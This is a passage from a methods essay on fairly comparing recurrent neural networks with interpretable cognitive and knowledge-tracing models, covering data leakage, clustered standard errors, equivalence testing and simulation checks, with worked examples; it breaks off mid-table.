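*Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Understand Human Reward Learning* (Song, Niv and Cai, 2021) shows both effects. In the task, 102 people built objects by choosing a colour, a shape and a pattern, and had to work out which features brought rewards. They had 64 possible choices on each trial. The best cognitive model, fitted to each person separately, had a likelihood per trial of 0.22, and a single LSTM for everybody was about 0.04 higher. But the LSTM did worse than the cognitive model on the first trial of each game, when it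 had no information about who was playing.

Song and colleagues then gave the network a three-number embedding for each participant. Predictions improved mostly on the first two trials of a game, which suggests that the original network had been inferring the type of player from those trials. The embedding made a larger difference when the networks generated their own choices. The original network reproduced only the average participant, but adding the embedding also reproduced the variation between participants, for instance in how often they switched.

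The network also had an advantage in its training data, which Song and colleagues enlarged by a factor of 1,024 by shuffling the features and dimensions, so that a game about red objects also became a game about blue ones. A cognitive model that treats all colours alike has this symmetry built into its equations, so the enlargement partly makes up for the network's lack of it. But Ji-An and colleagues point out that such shuffling can also hide real biases from a network. If someone always prefers red, shuffling the colours removes that preference from the training data.

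Embeddings give a pooled network some of the individual detail that a cognitive model has. Hierarchical fitting does the reverse, letting each person's cognitive model borrow data from the others. It assumes that everyone's parameters come from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the individuals. In the simplest case, the estimate for one person is a weighted average:

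$$\hat\alpha = w\,\alpha_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,\alpha_{\text{group}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of learning rates between people, and $s$ is the uncertainty in this person's own estimate. Suppose the group averages 0.3 with a spread of 0.1, and one person's few trials give a rate of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Then $w = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, and that person's estimate becomes 0.38. A person with more trials would have a smaller $s$, so their estimate would stay closer to the rate from their own trials.

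A fair comparison would set a network with embeddings against a hierarchical cognitive model, or a network without embeddings against a cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody. Hierarchical fitting might have narrowed the gap in the Horizon Task, where each person's logistic regression was fitted to few choices.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers have to choose many settings for a network, and trying more values usually finds better ones. Ji-An and colleagues tried up to five strengths of regularisation and three random starting points for each network, and used validation trials to decide when to stop training. For the cognitive models, they varied only the starting point.

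This is less lopsided than it sounds, because the cognitive models had few settings to tune, and choosing the equations is itself a form of tuning. Ji-An and colleagues could choose from more than 30 cognitive models, many of which earlier researchers had developed for the same tasks. When the best of many cognitive models ties with a single network, the search for a good cognitive model may have been more thorough than the search for a good network. The type of network also matters. *Distilling human decision-making dynamics* compared several small recurrent designs on a task that requires people to explore, and found that low-rank networks, whose recurrent weights have a restricted form, did better than both GRUs and disentangled networks. A cognitive model that ties with a GRU might therefore still lose to another network.

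Any search can also make the selected model look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 15 equally good networks, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 in NLL. The best of the 15 will on average look about 0.017 better than it really is, so reporting that score gives the network an advantage due to chance.

Nested cross-validation prevents this by using different trials to choose the settings and to report the score. Ji-An and colleagues divided an animal's data into ten parts and used nine to choose the settings. They fitted each candidate network to eight of these and checked it on the ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been used for checking. They scored only the best network on the tenth part. The search can still pick a network that did well by chance on the trials used for checking, but that doesn't inflate its score on the test trials.

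### Why AIC and BIC do not suit networks

Many cognitive modellers skip held-out data and use a formula that penalises a model for its parameters. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of trials and $L$ the probability the fitted model gives to all the data. Lower is better.

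On 1,000 trials, a GRU with 46 parameters would need an NLL per trial 0.044 lower than that of a two-parameter Q-learning model to be preferred by AIC, and 0.152 lower to be preferred by BIC. The BIC threshold is larger than the gap of about 0.12 between Q-learning and the network in Eckstein and colleagues' data. A researcher who relied on BIC could therefore choose the small model even when the network predicts new choices much better.

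The penalties assume that the data determine every parameter, so that each one adds a predictable amount of overfitting. This isn't true of networks. For example, if a unit has no influence on the output, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing any prediction, but the penalties still count them all. Regularisation and early stopping also restrict the weights, which makes the effective number of parameters hard to work out.

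Ji-An and colleagues also object that AIC and BIC estimate the error on new outcomes for inputs already in the training data. In a learning task, new data nearly always contain new histories, so the error on new inputs is the one that matters, and held-out trials measure it directly.

### A network that seemed to win easily

Most of these problems came up together in a dispute about predicting students' answers. Tutoring software needs to estimate what a student knows, and it does so by predicting whether they will get the next exercise right, a problem known as knowledge tracing. For two decades the standard model was Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT). It assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and gives each skill four parameters: the probability of having mastered it at the start, of learning it after an exercise, of guessing correctly without it ($g$), and of slipping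 up despite it ($s$). If $m$ is the current probability of mastery, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

$$p = m(1-s) + (1-m)g$$

With $m = 0.2$, $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, the probability of a correct answer is 0.34. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer raises $m$ to $0.18/0.34$, or about 0.53. A learning probability of 0.15 then raises $m$ to 0.60.

In 2015, Chris Piech and colleagues introduced Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT), an LSTM that reads all of a student's answers as one sequence. With 50 skills, DKT has roughly 250,000 parameters and BKT has 200. Piech and colleagues scored both models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of success to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. On data from ASSISTments, an online maths tutor, they reported 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for BKT.

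Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, ran BKT on the same split and got an AUC of 0.73. They suspect that the original comparison computed the two scores differently, pooling all answers for DKT but averaging over skills for BKT. This can change the score a great deal. Suppose students get 90% of exercises right on one skill and 50% on another, with equally many answers for each, and a model always predicts the skill's average. Its AUC is 0.5 within each skill but 0.74 on the pooled answers, because it gives higher predictions for the easier skill.

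Khajah and colleagues then asked what DKT could use that BKT could not. Ordinary BKT doesn't allow for forgetting, so it responds slowly to a run of recent mistakes. Adding forgetting raised its AUC to 0.83. Ordinary BKT also treats each skill separately, so it can't use the tendency of students who did well on earlier skills to do well on later ones (a correlation of 0.39). Adding a measure of general ability helped too, though the two changes together did no better than one alone. On a second dataset the extended BKT scored 0.75 against 0.76 for DKT, and on a third it scored 0.846 against 0.836. None of the extensions was new, and some came from Khajah and colleagues' own earlier work, but the 2015 comparison used the basic model.

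When Khajah and colleagues let BKT group the exercises into skills itself, it reached 0.90 on the ASSISTments data, well above DKT. But this version received each exercise's label, while DKT received only the skill. They concede that DKT might have done as well with the same labels.

In *Back to the basics*, Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) found that when an exercise involved two skills, the data file listed the student's answer twice, in consecutive rows. DKT reads the rows in order, so it received the answer in the first row before predicting it in the second. BKT didn't benefit, because it processes each skill separately. These copies made up about a quarter of the file. Wilson and colleagues reproduced DKT's 0.86 with the copies left in, but its advantage disappeared when they removed the copies.

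Simple models from item response theory, which predict an answer from the difference between a student's ability and an item's difficulty, matched or beat DKT on all three datasets. However, this comparison was not quite even either. On the two larger datasets, the simple models used the individual item each student was answering, while DKT used only broader categories because training it on single items took too much computation.

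The copies may also have affected Khajah and colleagues' 0.90. They used Piech's split of the data and don't mention removing duplicates. If BKT groups exercises by their own labels, both copies of an answer fall into the same sequence, and BKT can benefit from them just as DKT did.

Some leaks distort a score much more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured several kinds across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the inputs with averages from the whole dataset, which textbooks often warn against, raised the AUC by less than 0.005. Letting a model memorise cases that reappear in the test set raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme conditions.

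A leak can also lower a test score. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) at first measured how easy a problem was by averaging everybody's answers except the one to be predicted. If six out of ten students are right, this average is 5/9 for those who were right and 6/9 for those who were wrong, so it reveals the answer. The model learned to use this leak in training, and its test AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. Hand-built features for a small model need the same scrutiny as the network's inputs.

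### Where the dispute stands now

*When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) describes the results up to then as contradictory, and notes that Xiong and colleagues had also found a smaller gain for DKT in 2016. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) reports that questions with several skills still leak answers, which inflates the scores of DKT and similar networks, and proposes masking those answers.

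Attention-based networks now have the best scores on the usual benchmarks, according to *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), which keeps DKT as a recurrent baseline. BKT is still used in tutoring software, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026). Data splits have also improved. For example, *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) compares six models on the same split, with no student in more than one part.

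The networks' remaining lead seems to come partly from the information they receive. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 analysis of the 2009 ASSISTments data, which suggested that networks did better overall partly because they better predicted students' first attempts at a skill. For a first attempt, BKT can use only the average for that skill, while a network can use the student's earlier results on other skills.

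*When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (Saputra, 2026) tested this more directly. On a corrected version of the 2009 ASSISTments data, a GRU had an AUC of 0.732, against 0.695 for a logistic regression that counts each student's past successes and failures. On the 2015 ASSISTments data, Saputra gave each model only the student's last 20 answers. A logistic regression that used the counts and simple facts about the order of those answers, such as whether the latest was correct and how long ago the student last practised the skill, had an AUC of 0.705, slightly above the GRU's 0.699. A regression with only the counts had an AUC of 0.691.

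| Comparison on ASSISTments data | Interpretable model (AUC) | Recurrent network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Piech and colleagues, as reported in 2015 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Khajah and colleagues, BKT recomputed | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Khajah and colleagues, BKT with forgetting | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Saputra, corrected 2009 data, counts only | 0.695 | 0.732 |
| Saputra, 2015 data, same last 20 answers | 0.705 | 0.699 |

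Saputra used one split and one random starting point for the GRU, and limiting the history to 20 answers removes longer patterns that a recurrent network might exploit, so the last row doesn't show that regression is better in general. But the network's lead of 0.19 has shrunk to a few hundredths or less, and most of the original gap came from the scoring, the choice of baseline and the duplicated rows. Other leads may not be artefacts. Eckstein and colleagues tuned both kinds of model with the same search, and the network still kept its lead over 48 variants of Q-learning on their data.

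### Checks on a published comparison

A reader can first check the number of fitting trials per person. If it is in the low hundreds and each network was trained on only one person's data, a tie means little unless the paper also shows how the scores change with more data. If the network is still improving at the largest sample, a fair comparison needs more data.

It also helps to list all the information each model has when it makes a prediction, including the person's identity, earlier sessions, and the labels of the items. Such a list would have cast doubt on both DKT's early lead and BKT's 0.90. The baseline should be the best published version of the small model, and its fitting procedure should have converged. In Saputra's first run on the 2015 data, the solver for the logistic regression stopped before converging, so Saputra switched solvers and repeated the comparison with 5,000 new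 students. The exact release of the data also matters, since Saputra found that a widely used copy of the 2009 ASSISTments data differed from the corrected official file for 817 of 4,148 students.

The most informative check is to simulate choices from the fitted cognitive model, with as many people and trials as in the real experiment, and run the whole comparison on them. This requires the study's code. Because the cognitive model generated these choices, the network should at best match it on held-out data. If the network predicts clearly better, either information is leaking or the cognitive model was fitted badly, perhaps from too few trials per person. If the network predicts clearly worse, the experiment is too small to train it well, and the cognitive model could be missing structure in the real data even if the two models tie there.

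## How large a difference a small dataset can show

Even in a fair comparison, the scores depend on which people took part and which of their trials the researchers held out. Researchers therefore test whether the difference between two models is statistically significant. A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the models predict equally well, although researchers are often tempted to say so. The models may be alike, or the dataset may be too small to tell them apart. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the same warning about papers that claim "same accuracy" as a baseline.

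The choice of analysis can strongly affect how large a difference a small dataset can show. In an invented example, 20 participants each have 100 held-out trials in a two-option task. A small model predicts 72% of the 2,000 choices correctly, and an RNN predicts 74%.

### Three standard errors for one difference

The standard error of a difference estimates how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The simplest formula treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of 2,000 trials:

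$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{2000} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{2000}} \approx 0.014$$

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the network's lead could be anywhere from −0.8 to 4.8 points.

This formula wastes information, because both models predicted the same choices. A choice that goes against everything the person did before will probably catch out both models, and such trials say nothing about which is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to testing language models, therefore recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference between the models on each item first. Suppose the two models disagree on 200 of the 2,000 trials, and the RNN is right on 120 of these and the small model on 80. The difference is +1 on 120 trials, −1 on 80 and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.02, its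 variance is $0.1 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$, and

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.0996/2000} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 points. The interval shrinks to between 0.6 and 3.4 points, and the network now seems to have a clear lead.

But the paired formula still treats the 2,000 trials as independent, and they come from only 20 people. If the network suits some people much better than others, a new group of 20 could give quite a different result. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the differences within each participant before measuring how much they vary:

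$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_{ic}$ is the difference on trial $i$ of participant $c$, $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $n$ is the total number of trials. When everyone has the same number of trials, this is almost the same as calculating one difference per participant and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{20}$. If that standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error is 1.1 points.

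| Analysis of the 2-point lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of trials | 1.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| Paired, trials independent | 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Paired, participants independent | 1.1 | −0.3 to 4.3 |

The last row is the right one for a claim about people in general, and it doesn't show a lead by the usual standard. (A researcher who had predicted the network's lead in advance could use a one-sided test, which these data would just pass, with p ≈ 0.045.)

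Clustering can have a much larger effect than this. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

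Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) show in *Beyond Point Estimates* that accounting for the clustering of observations within people can reverse a conclusion. They used smartphone sensor data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting, and tested whether a small random forest scored above a benchmark of 0.755. It scored 0.774 on 25 people it had not been trained on. When they treated every observation as independent, the standard error was 0.004 and the result was highly significant. When they treated each person as the unit of analysis, the standard error was 0.02 and the result was no longer significant (p = 0.18).

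*Random Exploration is Random* reports a Wilson interval for each network's accuracy on the Horizon Task data. This standard interval for a proportion treats every game as independent, even though each participant played about 122 games. Each interval also describes only one model. For both reasons, the intervals can't show how precisely the study measured the 0.4-point gap in short games between the pooled networks and the pooled logistic regression.

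Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. Hong and colleagues found in simulations that with 50 clusters, their 95% intervals contained the true value slightly less than 95% of the time, and they warn that the method may fail with few clusters. Animal studies often have very few clusters. With two monkeys, as in one of Ji-An and colleagues' datasets, a 95% interval for monkeys in general would extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Such a study can show that a network predicts these two monkeys better, but it provides hardly any evidence about other monkeys.

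Counting the participants for whom each model is more accurate is also risky. In the example, the models disagree on about ten trials per person. For one person's difference to be significant at the 5% level, one model would have to be right on at least nine of those ten, a lead of 8 points. Most individual comparisons would therefore not be significant even if the network were several points better for everybody.

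### Testing for parity

To show parity, a researcher has to reverse the usual test. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least some margin $\delta$ and asks whether the data rule this out. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, set out the standard version, known as two one-sided tests. For a measured difference $\hat\Delta$, it calculates

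$$T_- = \frac{\hat\Delta + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat\Delta - \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

The first test must rule out a true difference of $-\delta$ or below, and the second must rule out $+\delta$ or above. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both is equivalent to the whole 90% interval lying between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval can be 90% instead of 95% because the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once, so only one of the tests can be passed in error. The engineering guide uses a stricter criterion, a 95% interval inside the margin.

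In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points. If the margin is 2 points, the measured difference equals it, so $T_+ = 0$ and the test fails with a p-value of 0.5. The data show neither a lead, by the two-sided standard, nor parity within 2 points. They do show parity within 4 points, but few people would find so wide a margin reassuring.

Even if both models had scored 73%, with the same variation between participants, the 90% interval for the difference would have been −1.9 to 1.9 points. That would be enough to show parity within 2 points but not within 1.

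Justifying the small model takes only half of this test, because predicting better than the network is no reason to reject it. A non-inferiority test checks whether the small model is worse by less than the margin. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses one to compare a model using 50 measurements from blood samples with one using 1,000, at margins of 0.05 and 0.10 in AUC. In the example, the small model could be as much as 3.9 points worse, so it would pass at a margin of 4 points and fail at 3.

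One model can be significantly more accurate than another and still be equivalent to it within a chosen margin. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for a language model, using 25 training runs at each. The difference in accuracy on one task was 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. One setting was clearly better, but the two were also equivalent within a margin of 1 point. With enough data, nearly every comparison will show a significant difference, and whether that difference matters then depends on the margin.

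Bayesian analysts apply the same idea by defining a region of practical equivalence, such as −1 to 1 point, and calculating the probability that the true difference lies inside it. With a flat prior, the example gives about an 18% probability that the models are within 1 point of each other, 81% that the network leads by more, and 1% that the small model does. These probabilities describe an inconclusive result better than "not significant" does. However, they depend on the prior, and Knopov and Shvai point out that the method doesn't control how often a researcher would wrongly declare equivalence.

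### How many participants it takes

If two models are truly equal, the number of participants needed to show parity in a paired comparison is roughly

$$N = \frac{s^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between participants. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each one-sided test. The 1.282 comes from the power, the chance that the study succeeds: with 80% power, the study may fail 20% of the time, 10% on each side. (Knopov and Shvai's own formula has a further factor of 2, because it compares separate sets of training runs.)

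With $s = 5$ and 80% power, showing that the models are within 1 point of each other takes about 214 participants, and showing that they are within 2 points takes about 54. At the same power, the smallest margin a study with 20 participants can show is about 3.4 points. Detecting a true lead of 2 points takes about 49 participants, roughly a quarter of the number needed to show that the models are within 1 point.

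Parity is easiest to show when the two models are exactly equal in accuracy. If the network's true lead is half a point, 214 participants give only about a 42% chance of showing that the models are within 1 point of each other, and 80% power requires about 620 participants. This matters to the case for the small model because a flexible network trained on enough data is likely to have some lead.

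Collecting more trials from each person helps only to a limited extent, because it does not reduce the real variation between people. In the example, chance on 100 trials contributes about 3 points to the standard deviation of 5. Because variances add, rather than standard deviations, real variation between people contributes about 4 points. With 400 held-out trials each, the study would still need about 150 participants, and with unlimited trials it would need about 130.

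### Overlapping training sets

The standard error of 1.1 points applies to two models that have already been fitted. Researchers often want to know which modelling *method* would do better if they refitted both models on a new sample. They usually use cross-validation for this, which means fitting each model several times.

The scores from the different fits are not independent. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their data, so an unusual participant affects nearly every fit. An ordinary t-test on the ten differences ignores this and finds too many significant results. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how far off it is. If the scores from $J$ splits have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, and $S^2$ is their sample variance, the variance of their mean is on average

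$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right) S^2$$

The usual test includes only the $1/J$. Since $\rho$ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio approximated it by the share of the data in the test set. For training sets of size $n_1$ and test sets of size $n_2$, this gives the corrected variance

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right) S^2$$

The second term doesn't shrink as the number of splits grows, because repeating the cross-validation produces no new data. In their simulations, using more than 15 splits hardly improved the test.

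*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example of 50 differences from repeated tenfold cross-validation, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The naive standard error is 0.0057, which gives a t-value of 4.42 and a p-value below 0.0001. With the corrected standard error of 0.0145, the t-value falls to 1.73 and the p-value rises to 0.09. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) reports naive p-values between $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-56}$ for its own comparisons, but only for transparency, because they are unreliable as evidence.

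Suppose the researcher had fitted both models to 18 of the 20 participants and tested them on the other two, ten times, and the differences varied between people as before. The correction would raise the standard error from 1.1 points to 1.6, and the 95% interval would run from −1.7 to 5.7.

Nadeau and Bengio's formula is still an approximation. It assumes that a model's error on a trial depends on the trial and the size of the training set, but not on which data that set contains. Flexible networks may well violate this assumption. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the cross-validation variance is unbiased for all kinds of data. In practice the correction is usually somewhat conservative, but not always. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) found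 that, in the simplest case of a related kind of test, the correction overstated the variance with few folds and understated it with many.

The correction also does not make one dataset representative of others. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) makes this point about software projects from a few organisations. Likewise, ten-fold cross-validation on one animal's trials can show how well a model would predict more trials from that animal, but not trials from another animal.

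### Variation between random seeds

A network's score also depends on the random numbers that set its initial weights and the order of its training data. Researchers fix these with a number called a seed. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seeds. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the worst copy was 8 points below the median. A GRU fitted to choices may vary less or more, and researchers can only find out by retraining it with different seeds.

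If the RNN in the example varied by 1 point between seeds, and the small model always converged to the same solution, the standard error for one trained network would be

$$\sqrt{1.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.5$$

points. Averaging the scores of five networks would reduce it to 1.2. Adding participants reduces only the first term, so a large study with a single trained network can still give a misleading comparison of the two methods.

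Knopov and Shvai began with a comparison of two training methods that Knopov had published earlier. Each method had two runs, and their average AUCs differed by 0.0056. The 90% interval for the difference, −0.032 to 0.043, was far too wide to show equivalence within 0.01. They estimate that the study had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical, and that it needed 12 runs of each for 80% power. They treat the 12 as an order of magnitude, because two runs per method give a very uncertain estimate of the variation. They suggest measuring the variation first with four to six runs, but a short trial can miss rare failures. Even ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

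### How close Eckstein and colleagues' tie was

The most informative tie so far is between Memory-ANN, the partly readable network, and the unrestricted RNN in Eckstein and colleagues' data. Both had a likelihood per trial of 68.3%, and the paired test found no significant difference ($t = 0.32$, $p = 0.75$). We can't tell from the p-value how large a difference the test could have missed. The paper doesn't report a standard error for the difference, so the estimates below are rough ones derived from its other results, not Eckstein and colleagues' own.

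Each score has a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either way. If the two scores were independent, the interval for their difference would be about 2 points either way, so a real lead of a point or more could easily go unnoticed. The paired tests are much more precise. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is the difference divided by t:

| Comparison | Difference in points | t | Implied standard error |
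|---|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning model and RNN | 7.7 | 28.9 | 0.27 |
| RL-ANN and RNN | 7.5 | 32.7 | 0.23 |
| Context-ANN and RNN | 2.9 | 16.8 | 0.17 |
| Context-ANN and Memory-ANN | 2.9 | 17.9 | 0.16 |

The standard error of the difference tends to be smaller for models with closer scores, so 0.17 is a reasonable guess for Memory-ANN and the RNN. With $t = 0.32$, the difference would then be about 0.05 points, which is consistent with both scores rounding to 68.3.

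However, these tests treated 413 blocks of trials as independent, though the blocks came from only 86 people. If one model fits some people better, the difference between the models will be similar in all of a person's blocks. At the extreme, if all of a person's blocks show the same difference, the study has only 86 independent observations, and the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{413/86} \approx 2.2$, to about 0.37.

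The 90% interval rules out a lead of more than about 0.3 points for either model if the standard error is 0.17, and more than about 0.7 points if it is 0.37. Even 0.7 points is only 9% of the RNN's 7.7-point lead over Q-learning, so Memory-ANN probably recovers at least nine-tenths of that lead, which is a much stronger result than finding no significant difference.

The standard error could be higher than the guessed 0.17, but not above about 0.31, because both scores round to 68.3, so they differ by less than 0.1, and $t = 0.32$. With the most extreme clustering, a standard error of 0.31 would allow a lead of up to about 1.2 points. So the data support parity within 1 point fairly well, but parity within half a point only if the blocks are nearly independent. None of these figures include the uncertainty from retraining the networks with new seeds or on other participants, which the published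 tests can't measure.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers should choose the margin before they see the scores, because afterwards they can always find one that the data meet. The margin shouldn't depend on the sample size either, so having few participants doesn't justify a wide one. Hong and colleagues set a margin of 0.036 partly to suit their 25 test participants, but they say this was only for illustration.

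How much a margin of 1 point matters depends on the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. If guessing scores 50% and the ceiling is 80%, the margin is about 3% of the 30 points a model could gain over guessing. If the ceiling is 75% and a small model scores 72%, the same margin is a third of the gap between the model and the ceiling. However, a ceiling estimated with a network may be too low, which would make the small model look closer to the true ceiling than it is.

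Another option is to require the small model to keep a certain share of an improvement that matters, as Kasenberg and colleagues did in their search for simpler programs. In the Horizon Task, the logistic regression improves on guessing by 0.150 in NLL, so a one-tenth margin would be 0.015. The best network's lead over the regression was 0.117, nearly eight times as large. This kind of margin has a clear meaning, but a very poor baseline makes the improvement look large and the margin generous.

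When somebody will act on the predictions, the consequences of errors are the better guide. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. They used 0.01 in AUC because they judged that a smaller gain would not justify the extra work of implementing the new method. In tutoring software that makes a million predictions, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more mistakes. That may be acceptable if each mistake gives a student one unnecessary exercise, but not if the predictions decide who passes a course.

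In a psychology experiment, a wrong prediction usually does no harm. The risk is overlooking a mechanism, and it is much harder to say how large a difference in score would reveal one. The units make this even harder. Researchers measure NLL in nats when they use natural logarithms, as in all the examples so far. A lead of 0.01 nats per trial means that the better model gives the actual choices a probability about 1% higher, since $e^{0.01} \approx 1.01$. If the small model gives a typical choice a probability of 0.600, the network gives it 0.606, and few people would give up a readable model for an improvement that small.

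Over 10,000 trials, however, the same lead adds up to 100 nats, so the network makes the whole dataset $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as probable as the small model does. Both figures are correct, but the 1% measures the size of the lead, while the 100 nats measure how strongly these data favour one fitted model over the other. A researcher who reports only the total can make almost any difference look important by collecting more trials.

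Even the 100-nat lead may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the 10,000 trials come from 100 people, the network leads by an average of 1 nat per person. If that lead has a standard deviation of 5 nats between people, the standard error is 0.5 and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 2 nats per person, so the lead would barely be significant for people in general.

A small average difference can also include a large difference on a few trials. A lead of 0.01 nats per trial could mean a tiny improvement on every trial, or an improvement of 0.2 nats on one trial in twenty and none on the rest. In the second case, the network would give the actual choices on those few trials a probability about 22% higher than the small model does. If those trials all follow the same kind of event, such as a reversal, the small model may be missing something a psychologist would want to know about, even though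 it passes a test for parity at a margin of 0.02 nats per trial.

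## Whether equal scores mean the same behaviour and the same mechanism

Two models with the same average score can also behave differently over a whole task. In next-choice prediction, a model receives the participant's real choices and rewards up to the current trial and predicts only the next choice. If it predicts wrongly, it still receives the real choice before its next prediction, so its mistakes don't accumulate.

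Suppose the better of two options changes halfway through 100 trials. A participant picks the first option for 55 trials and the second for the other 45. One model ignores rewards and repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. Fitted to this participant, that probability is 98/99. The model predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly and has an NLL of only 0.056, which few models of learning could beat. But when the model generates choices, it starts with either option at random and stays with it for 99 trials on average. Over many simulations it picks the better option half the time, whereas the participant picked it on 95 of the 100 trials.

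Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a repetition model like this to show why good predictions are not enough. They follow Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin, who argued in 2017 that a model must also reproduce the effect of interest in simulation. Simulation can rule out every candidate, whereas comparing scores only ranks them, and the top-ranked model may still be unable to produce the behaviour the experiment was meant to study.

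Researchers usually check a model's behaviour with open-loop simulation. The fitted model makes its own choices through the whole task and receives the rewards those choices earn, without being given the participant's real choices or rewards. Even a perfect model wouldn't repeat a person's exact choices, so researchers compare summaries, such as how quickly people and models switch after a reversal. A model may match some summaries but not others, so the result depends on which ones the researchers choose. Errors also accumulate in a simulation. If a model is slightly too likely to repeat its choices, its predictive score may barely change, but a simulated participant may stay on one option for far too long.

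### Simulated choices in the four-option task

Eckstein and colleagues ran their fitted models on the same reward schedules as their participants and compared the resulting choices.

| | Average run of identical choices | Cyclic sequences | Compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 5.37 | 1.73 |
| RL-ANN | 4.5 | 2.68 | 1.45 |
| Context-ANN | 5.5 | 3.87 | 1.60 |
| Memory-ANN | 7.5 | 4.62 | 1.74 |

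In a cyclic sequence, a person tries each of the four options once in four consecutive trials, perhaps to check whether a better one has appeared. Compressibility measures how regular the choices are by how much a standard compression algorithm shrinks them. A score of 1.73 means that random choices take up 1.73 times as much space after compression as the person's choices.

Memory-ANN came closest to people on all three measures, but it still produced significantly fewer cyclic sequences than people did. The length of its runs did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.075), but the t-value of 1.8 implies a standard error of about 0.33 trials, so its runs could easily be a full trial too long.

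None of these measures is very informative alone. A model that chose at random would produce about 14 cyclic sequences (counting overlapping ones) in a block of 150 trials, far more than people do, but its runs would average only 1.3 trials.

Another comparison shows more clearly what the simpler models lack. Eckstein and colleagues looked at cases where someone had just chosen the same option twice. For a given latest reward, people were more likely to choose the option again if the reward before it had been smaller, as if they expected the improvement to continue. Q-learning predicts the opposite. With a learning rate of 0.3, the earlier reward has a weight of 0.21, so the option's value is 8.4 points higher after rewards of 80 and then 60 than after 40 and then 60. Changing the learning rate changes the size of this difference but not its direction. RL-ANN also showed the reverse of the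 human pattern, while Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced it.

In these data, simulation and prediction ranked the models the same way. The best Q-learning model and RL-ANN had nearly equal scores and also behaved alike when simulated, but both differed from people in a specific way that the scores could not reveal.

### Which published effects CORE reproduced

Binz and Schulz tested CORE, their model of 137 experiments, on a much wider range of behaviour. They used AI agents to write a simulator and an analysis script for each experiment, then checked whether the simulated choices showed the main effects the original studies reported. After filtering, 67 effects from 47 experiments remained, and CORE reproduced 50 of them.

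| Domain | Effects reproduced | Example of an effect that CORE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
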